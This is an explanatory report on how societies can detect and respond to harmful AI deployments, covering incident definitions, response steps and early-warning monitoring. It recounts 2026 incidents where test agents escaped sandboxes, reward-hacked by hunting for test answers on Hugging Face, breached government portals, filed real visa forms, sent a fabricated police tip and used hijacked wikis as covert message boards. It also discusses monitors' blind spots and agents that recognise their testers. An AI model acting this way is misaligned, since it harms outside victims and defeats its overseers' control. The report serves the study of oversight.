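# How societies can respond to harmful AI deployments: early warning, incident response and democratic safeguards

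## What societal resilience to AI means

Societal resilience to artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms that involve AI systems. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can write text, produce code and do many other tasks. People who plan for disasters, epidemics and climate change used the idea of resilience long before AI researchers did. Applied to AI, it concerns the world around a model more than the model itself: whether anyone notices that something has gone wrong, who hears about it, what keeps running in the meantime and who repairs the damage.

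A cyberattack on a company illustrates the four verbs. The company resists the attack with multi-factor authentication, which makes a break-in less likely by requiring a second proof of identity besides a password. If the attacker does get in, a network split into separate segments helps the company absorb the attack, because critical operations can continue while technicians isolate the infected part. The company recovers by rebuilding its machines from offline backups, without paying a ransom. Adaptation follows when the company reports the attack to a qualified body and others close the same gap. Strengthening one part of a system may be of little use if another part remains weak. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work and flights continued to run late.

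### Why safeguards inside the model are not enough

AI developers already filter what users type and what models answer, withhold some systems from some customers, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call such measures capability-modifying interventions. They contrast them with adaptation, which means changing other parts of society so that the AI capabilities already in circulation do less damage. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Bernardi and colleagues want both, and argue that adaptation is needed because safeguards always leave some risk.

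Some of the remaining risk comes from failures in developers' safeguards. Users find prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and thieves could steal a model. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Users can then retrain the model until it no longer refuses, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

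Capabilities also spread. The computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, according to an estimate cited by Bernardi and colleagues. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024 about 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues argue that supervising ever smaller developers would be both impractical and undesirable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda with contributors from 13 countries, estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). On that estimate, a capability that a careful company keeps behind filters today will be available without them in about a year or less.

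Some harms appear only when a model is in use, because developers cannot test it beforehand with every combination of tools, people, institutions and other AI systems it will encounter. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents from different companies now interact on the web, and the Singapore Consensus describes the results as largely unpredictable.

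Safeguards on AI models also restrict legitimate uses, because they are imprecise. A developer that removes a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but would certainly hinder students and scientists. Screening orders for synthetic DNA happens later, when someone tries to buy the material, so it can stop a dangerous order without limiting what students can learn.

The need for societal resilience does not excuse poor safeguards. The Singapore Consensus raised resilience to one of its four main research areas because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was insufficient, but it also describes many recent incidents as preventable with existing methods. Developers had these methods but lacked the incentive to use them, so societies now have to deal with some harm that better practice would have prevented.

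The case for needing resilience is stronger than the evidence that it works. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little concrete research on how well such measures work against AI harms, so advocates rely on precedents, often road safety. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by a co-author of the 2024 paper, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, and credits seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because a car crash has a visible cause, whereas AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, as the 2024 paper acknowledges. Cars also improved far more slowly than AI.

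### Avoid, defend, remedy

To find where a society can step in, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, the use of fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. A developer builds a model that writes convincing messages, and the model becomes available to many users. A criminal uses it to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer. An employee falls for one, and the criminal gains access to sensitive files, which is the initial harm. The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

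Safeguards act on the development and diffusion of AI, while adaptation acts on all the stages that follow. Adaptation measures are grouped by the stage they are meant to prevent.

- To avoid the harmful use, the manufacturer can make the names and contact details of its staff hard to find, and the state can prosecute phishing. Punishment comes after a crime, but the authors still class it as avoidance, since its protective effect lies in discouraging the next attempt.
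- To defend against the initial harm once the messages are on their way, the company can train its staff, flag suspicious emails, and restrict the most sensitive files to a few people who need a colleague's approval to open them.
- To remedy the breach after it has happened, the company can have seeded its servers with false documents, so that the buyer cannot trust what it bought. The government can make it less attractive for engineers with the relevant know-how to work for the buyer. In an ordinary financial scam, the remedy might be insurance or compensation for the victim.

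The same scheme applies to election manipulation. The use is the production of fake recordings or news stories, the initial harm is that voters believe something false that they otherwise would not have, and the impact is a result that departs from what voters wanted, along with a loss of trust. Avoidance includes criminal penalties for interference and checks that a social media account belongs to a human being. Labels that record where a photograph came from help with defence. As a remedy, an impartial inquiry can establish what happened, and in an extreme case the authorities can hold the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. The authors offer these measures as illustrations, without endorsing any of them. The example suggests why remedy is the weakest of the three to rely on, since nobody can restore an election campaign the way a company can restore its files.

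Measures like these become outdated quickly, so the framework also includes a repeating cycle. Society identifies and assesses AI risks, weighs the benefits and drawbacks of possible responses, puts the chosen ones into practice, measures whether they work, and starts again with whatever risk remains. The cycle can begin before any harm occurs. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure against cyberattack in anticipation of AI tools that find software flaws. More often, societies understand a risk but are slow to act. They took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. With AI, the likely obstacles are that officials, companies and the public do not share an understanding of the problem, that institutions lack the staff or powers to act, and that one country's measures depend on another's.

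Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" only for the capacity to keep this cycle going. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also use it for resisting, absorbing and recovering. The two accounts are largely compatible, because avoidance and defence are forms of resistance, remedy covers absorption and recovery, and the cycle is how societies adapt.

### Three sources of harm

An AI system can act outside its instructions, a person can misuse one, or a government can misuse AI it controls. The damage may look much the same, but the three cases differ in who holds the evidence and who can be trusted to act on it.

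When an AI system acts outside its instructions, there may be no culprit. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model under test at the AI company Anthropic that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website without being told to. The threat of prosecution does not deter a model. Much of the evidence is in the logs of the company running it, so the public depends on that company to notice the problem, report it and be able to stop the system.

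Misuse by people is more familiar. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack with stolen passwords. AI widened the attacker's reach more than it changed the method. The police have a culprit to pursue in this case, and ordinary precautions still help a good deal, since the compromised devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

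Harmful uses of AI are harder to stop when the government is responsible. AI that helps officials make sense of vast streams of data could also serve surveillance and social control, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, has an entry on a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. He pleaded guilty to illegally accessing confidential police databases, so the ordinary justice system could handle the case. It could not be relied on if the tracking were government policy, because the police and prosecutors would answer to the government responsible. Courts, legislatures, independent auditors and the press would then have to hold the government to account, which they can do only if they know what systems it runs.

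### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

The definition of "incident" determines which events somebody has to report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, settled on a definition in 2024, which the blog beSpacific reproduces. It covers any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.

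This definition requires harm, so it would exclude a model that got out of its test environment but damaged nothing, even though most people would want to hear about that. US agencies have since supplied a term for such an event. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean the most advanced AI. It defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and thereby compromise the explicit or implicit limits that an operator set to define the task or to keep humans in charge. The event need not affect any outsider. The agencies have not specified how significant an action must be, leaving a severity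 scale to future work.

Combined, the two definitions describe an incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or breaches a limit set for the system. Laws generally define incidents more narrowly.

A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The US agencies use the term only for control incidents. The OECD's closest equivalent, explained in *Name it to tame it*, is the "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses are useful because they expose a weak control before it causes harm. Designers of reporting systems choose whether to collect them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven features on which such systems differ, including the degree to which a risk has materialised.

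A control incident differs from a cybersecurity incident, though one event can be both. In a control incident, the AI is the source of the trouble, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or information and endangers its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation to a NIST workshop, similarly distinguished AI as the object of an attack from AI as the subject that causes harm.

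| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's server, uninstructed | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes payments that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |
| An attacker hides instructions in a web page and hijacks an agent | No: the attacker instructed it | Yes |
| A thief copies a company's model | No | Yes |

A hijacked agent looks to its operator like an agent out of control, but the agencies count its actions as instructed because a hostile person gave the instruction. The two kinds of incident need different responses. After a hijacking, investigators look for the attacker and close the route the attacker used. After a control incident, they may find that there was no intruder and that the agent misused access its operator had given it. The fault to correct is then in the model or in the limits around it.

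### The order of a response

The natural order of a public response to an incident is to notice, report, investigate, contain, recover and correct. For example, if a company's AI purchasing agent starts making payments that nobody approved, someone has to notice them and recognize that an AI system made them. The company reports this to an authority, which can then check whether other users of the same model have had similar trouble. Investigators read the agent's logs to find out what it did and whether anyone instructed it. The company cuts off access for the agent and any copies of it, and the bank returns the money. The last step is correction, in which the developer changes the model, the company tightens the agent's permissions, and regulators may change a rule.

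In practice the steps overlap. A company that sees money leaving its account should stop the agent before it knows why the agent acted, as long as it keeps the logs. The US agencies also divide the process differently, into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They can put reporting last because they write for the company, which already knows what happened, while everyone else first learns of it from the report, a leak or the damage.

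It is still unsettled how responsibilities should be divided between a model's developers, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a May discussion among more than 400 participants, lists this division among the tasks ahead.

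## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how slowly they surfaced

In 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into outside computer systems, and in two cases submitted forms on live government websites, without anyone telling them to. Most of these events would count as control incidents under the US definition. The agents were being tested or trained, and they reached the outside world either through flaws in the software meant to keep them off the internet or through web access that the test allowed. The known damage was limited, and the incidents matter more for what they show about noticing and reporting, the first two steps of a response. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the only victim known to have detected an intrusion itself. An Australian government agency and the Philadelphia police each learned what had happened from the company responsible, eleven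 or twelve weeks later.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was measuring how well two models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The prototype did most of the damage. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that it could see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test exercises and went looking for them. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward by some route other than doing the task as intended. The agents ran code on 41 of the units that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

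Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

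OpenAI discovered its part in the attack while investigating odd activity that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. A monitoring tool had flagged the activity inside OpenAI's research systems on 19 July. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up after the attack, so the two companies had probably been investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

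Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI "waited" until five days after Hugging Face's announcement to confirm its role. That is a little unfair by OpenAI's account, which says it went public about a day after making the connection. The more serious delay came earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to similar activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and closed the gaps they knew of. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet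 again the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The company's alarms worked and people answered them, but it had no way to get what those people saw to someone who would treat it as a warning about the models rather than a server fault.

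OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. It blocked the test on 20 July, said it had shut down most work with that family of models by 23 July, and ended all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malice.

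### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the Australian case only because the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search its records for other outsiders its agents might have affected. During training and testing in June, the company had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 19 June it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

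OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a search that covered billions of training and test runs. It told Australia on 10 September, by email at 2.42 am Australian time. The email went to an inbox where Services Australia, which runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September and called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

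According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. But the agency could still confirm the flaw in mid-September, so the portal had been open for almost three months to anyone else who found it. A warning in mid-August would have cut that exposure by about four weeks.

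OpenAI's agents had also breached the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. Smalley and Greig report that the company judged the approach to the Institute of Health and Welfare too minor to disclose under its own criterion, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That judgment may well be right, but OpenAI set the threshold and applied it alone, and the institute had no say in whether it was told.

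OpenAI apologised on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), for its models' unauthorised entry into government websites, and said it should have handled its response better. The company said it had waited in August so that it could finish investigating and give the government a full account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company conceded that it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI also cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, so agents there see only stored copies of web pages.

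The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures, though well tested against malicious attacks, were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether they were dealing with anything new, so nobody considered the wider implications early on. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, which supports these findings. An earlier email would have helped, though sending it to the right person might have helped nearly as much.

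### Breaches and false forms in Anthropic's and Google's tests

In July Anthropic disclosed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked them. Anthropic published a detailed report on the breaches but had not named the victims by late September. Withholding the names may protect the victims from embarrassment or further attack, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to compare Anthropic's account with the victims' own, as they can in the cases of Hugging Face and Services Australia.

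Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment. It gives no exact dates. The laboratory's involvement makes it less clear who should have disclosed the hacks. The laboratory was running the test and Google had built the model, so each could have expected the other to do it.

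Two further incidents at Anthropic involved no hacking. In the visa case, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, as Hoefer explains. It did so once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the matter to the government.

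The incidents caused almost no harm. The single application in May was the kind of small warning that can prevent a larger failure, and Anthropic had about three months to act on it. If it had noticed and repaired the test, the 19 applications in August could have been avoided. The political reaction was out of proportion to the damage. In response, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force took its first action, telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour and remedy it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

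The other incident began with a test in which a model interacted with randomly selected websites. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can leave information about unsolved killings in Philadelphia. The model made up a tip and submitted it to the police, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I may have information regarding this case." The local station 6abc dated the tip to 18 July, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

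Anthropic noticed the false tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police department announced it on 9 October and criticised the company for the delay. The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, according to *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (Bonifacic, 2026). That was partly luck, since a more plausible tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person while Anthropic was still unaware of it. The company has since changed how it runs such tests.

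### Where the time went

The table gives the four dates for each incident, with the time since the event in brackets. For repeated events, the count starts from the first.

| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Victim or government told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | Attack: 16 July, from Hugging Face (5 days). OpenAI's role: 21 July (10 days) |
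| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 23 September, from the prime minister (96 days) |
| Gemini, three companies | Date unclear | Date unclear | Date unclear | After a wait of nearly two months, following a press query |
| Claude, at least three organisations | Date unclear | Date unclear | Date unclear | July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic model, visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Date unclear | Date unclear | October, from Anthropic (about five months) |
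| Anthropic model, Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Late September (about 10 weeks) | Early October (about 11 weeks) | 9 October, from the police (83 days) |

In all three incidents with a full set of dates, discovery took longer than all the reporting that followed. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell Australia, and the public learned of it 13 days after that. Anthropic took about ten weeks to find the Philadelphia tip, then a week or two to tell the police. The Hugging Face incident took nine days to discover and one more to announce.

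Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to disclose such incidents. A legal deadline that started when the company discovered the incident could have removed most of the 29 days in the Australian case. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and would have shortened the delay in Philadelphia very little. Reducing those delays would have required OpenAI and Anthropic to watch their agents more closely during tests.

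Some evidence suggests that the incidents could have been detected sooner. OpenAI uses an automatic review system in its products to catch dangerous actions by agents, but the models in the Hugging Face tests ran without it. After the incident, the company applied the system to records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the models' dangerous actions. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian breach and paged a team for urgent review. Both claims come from the company and concern attacks it already knew about, so they probably overstate how well the tools work. Even so, they suggest that the technology for faster detection already existed, and that much of the delay arose because research systems were monitored less closely than commercial ones.

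The victims could do little to make up for this. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre but learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. The Philadelphia police had received a false tip through a public form, and nothing obvious connected it to an AI company. Hugging Face detected its intruder and could tell that it was an AI agent, but not whose. Only OpenAI had the records that showed this, and for four days after Hugging Face's announcement it did not make the connection.

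The company responsible was not always the first to speak publicly. Hugging Face, the Australian prime minister and the Philadelphia police each made the first announcement in their own case, and the Gemini breaches became public only after a reporter asked. The exceptions are Anthropic's disclosures of its cyber test breaches and of the visa applications.

### How far the evidence reaches

These are the cases that became public, and there is no way to tell how many did not. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that on 5 September OpenAI acknowledged its agents had taken over wiki sites to use as message boards. Reuters had already reported that a swarm of them had hijacked a communally edited German site earlier in the year. Over the summer OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website,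 as Smalley and Greig report. The Australian breaches surfaced because OpenAI searched for past incidents. A company that searches its old records thoroughly will have more incidents to disclose than one that does not, so a long list may reflect diligence as much as dangerous models.

The incidents cannot be used to calculate how often such breaches occur. OpenAI searched billions of past runs and found a small number of breaches that it thought worth disclosing. Serious events look rare on that basis, but the figure depends on how well the search worked and what the company considered serious enough to disclose. There is no comparable total for Anthropic or Google.

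Tests also differ from ordinary use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had none of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often the agents that customers use will break out. They are better evidence of the companies' ability to notice a breach, but breaches may take longer to find in ordinary use. The developer has the whole record of a test in its own systems, whereas the relevant logs may be split between two or more organisations when a customer runs an agent.

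Much of the chronology relies on the companies' own accounts. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident from outside, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That window leaves out the warnings of May, June and early July, and everything OpenAI did after the alert on 19 July. In Australia, the tabled documents can be used to check events from 10 September onwards, but the date OpenAI first knew comes from OpenAI. The Philadelphia police likewise relied on Anthropic's description of its own test. A company that has been slow to disclose an incident has an interest in dating its discovery late. If any of these dates are wrong, the company most likely knew earlier than it has said, and more of the delay was in telling people than the table shows.

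## Early warning of dangerous capabilities and deployments

In most of the 2026 incidents, the company responsible had the evidence in its own records for weeks before anyone acted on it. Early warning is meant to prevent such delays. Ideally the warning comes before any harm, when tests show that a model has gained a dangerous ability or when people begin to use AI in a risky way.

An early warning has four steps, and it achieves little if any of them is missing. First, someone detects a signal, such as a jump in a model's hacking scores. Second, the signal crosses a threshold that separates ordinary variation from what deserves attention. Third, a designated person or body judges what the signal means. Fourth, that judgment leads to an action, such as delaying a release, stopping a test or telling a possible victim.

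In OpenAI's cyber tests, more than one of these steps failed. No rule required anyone to raise an alarm about the models when the agents' message board was discovered, and when an alert did go off in June, the staff on call saw no need to stop the test.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. It finds no consensus on which abilities could lead to such a loss of control or on the best warning signs. It also finds that companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, each company decides under pressure, with a test or a product launch at stake, whether what it has seen is serious.

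### Where signals come from

Governments get their most direct signals by testing models themselves. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The testers give a model a series of tasks in a controlled environment and record which ones it completes, so they can compare each new model with the last.

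The trend across models is often more useful than any single score. AISI's first report on the abilities of advanced AI found that the length of some cyber tasks that AI can complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government. If that continued, and today's models could complete a one-hour task, models in two years could complete an eight-hour one. A hospital or power company could use such a forecast to decide how soon to replace old software.

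Some tests are better indicators of real danger than others. When AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it found continued improvement on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It also found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The second result is more worrying because a real attacker usually has to complete a whole sequence of steps.

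Test results are stronger evidence of danger than of safety. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with better tools or more attempts. Somani and colleagues warn that models might also behave differently during tests. In April 2026 AISI described putting the open-source agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can work out that much can probably also tell when it is being tested.

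Developers see different evidence, because their customers' requests pass through their computers. They publish some of what they find in threat reports. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September, and it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities before telling the public. Such reports help other defenders recognise the same method. But each developer sees only its own customers and chooses which cases to publish, so a lack of reports does not mean there was no misuse.

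Incident reports that the law requires add another signal, though they usually arrive after the event.

Measurements of ordinary use can show where to look before anything goes wrong. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* examined 177,436 tools for AI agents, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is software that lets a model do something beyond producing text, such as send an email or make a payment. The tools came from public repositories that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The study sorted them into tools that read data, help analyse it or act on the outside world. Digital Watch's *Software development dominates AI agent tool usage* reports that software development dominated, with a growing shift towards tools that act directly.

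Unlike most sources of signals, this method requires no cooperation from AI companies, but it is slow and indirect. The data may include public tools that few people use, and it would omit a bank's private tools. A financial regulator can learn from the study that agents with access to payments are becoming common, but not which agent is about to empty an account.

### Why most alarms are false

Very dangerous deployments are rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 deployments, of which 5 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it flags 4.5 harmful deployments and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are true.

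A second check makes alarms much more reliable if it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent. It confirms 90% of the true alarms, which leaves about 4, and repeats 1% of the false ones, which leaves 1. About 80% of the remaining alarms are then true. However, requiring both checks to agree means missing 19% of the harmful deployments, compared with 10% for the first check alone.

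| Monitoring | Harmful deployments flagged, out of 5 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4.5 | About 100 | 4% |
| One stricter check, which catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 3 | About 10 | 23% |
| Two independent checks | About 4 | About 1 | 80% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | About 4 | About 50 | 7% |

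The last row shows how much depends on the two checks being independent. A security company that uses AI to attack its clients' systems with their permission looks much like a criminal. If both checks use only the agent's behavior as evidence, both will flag this permitted work for the same reason. The second check needs different evidence, such as the client's contract. Two monitors built on the same AI model, or two teams reading the same incomplete logs from a developer, could easily make the same mistakes. They could also have the same blind spots, in which case a harmful agent that fooled one would fool the other.

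If an analyst needs two days to examine each alarm, the single check creates about 209 days of work, or nearly a year for one person. Two independent checks would reduce this to about ten days, plus the work of running the second check. The workload grows quickly with the number of agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that Meta's agent system Muse, released in September 2026, quickly reached over four million users. If each user's agent counted as one deployment, the single check would raise about 42,000 alarms and occupy some 380 analysts for a year. An agency with too few analysts would soon start closing alarms unread, including true ones.

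Harmful runs may also be much rarer than 5 in 10,000, as OpenAI's search of its past runs suggests. If one run in a million were harmful, fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be true, even with two independent checks.

A stricter threshold reduces the workload, but in the table it misses two of the five harmful deployments. The right threshold depends on the action that follows. Reading an agent's logs takes little effort, so a 4% chance of finding something serious may well justify it. Shutting down a hospital's AI system on the same evidence would do needless damage 24 times out of 25. A sensible system sets a low threshold for taking a closer look and requires more evidence for each more drastic step.

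### Qualified alerts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act follows roughly this pattern. It sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send a "qualified alert" under Article 90 to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel needs only reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and include a point of contact at the model's provider.

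After informing the board that represents the member states, the Commission may investigate the matter by demanding documents from the company and evaluating the model itself. It can ask the company to take measures against the risk only if that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate.

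An alert therefore only starts an inquiry, which is appropriate for a signal that may well be false. The duty to respond is weak, because the Commission "may" act on an alert and Article 90 sets no deadline for deciding whether to act. The panel also has no direct right to a company's data. It can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but it must already know enough to justify the request. A sign like OpenAI's message board, known only to one internal team, would have been unlikely to reach the panel unless someone inside the company had reported it.

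### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders with access to a company's internal data can see signals that would never reach such a panel. The best example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. If AI helps to build better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before evaluators, regulators and potential victims have prepared for them.

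Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw forecasts of a future model's results, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the evaluators worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

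METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Scores on Anthropic's version of this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier progress had been faster than its own scores suggested.

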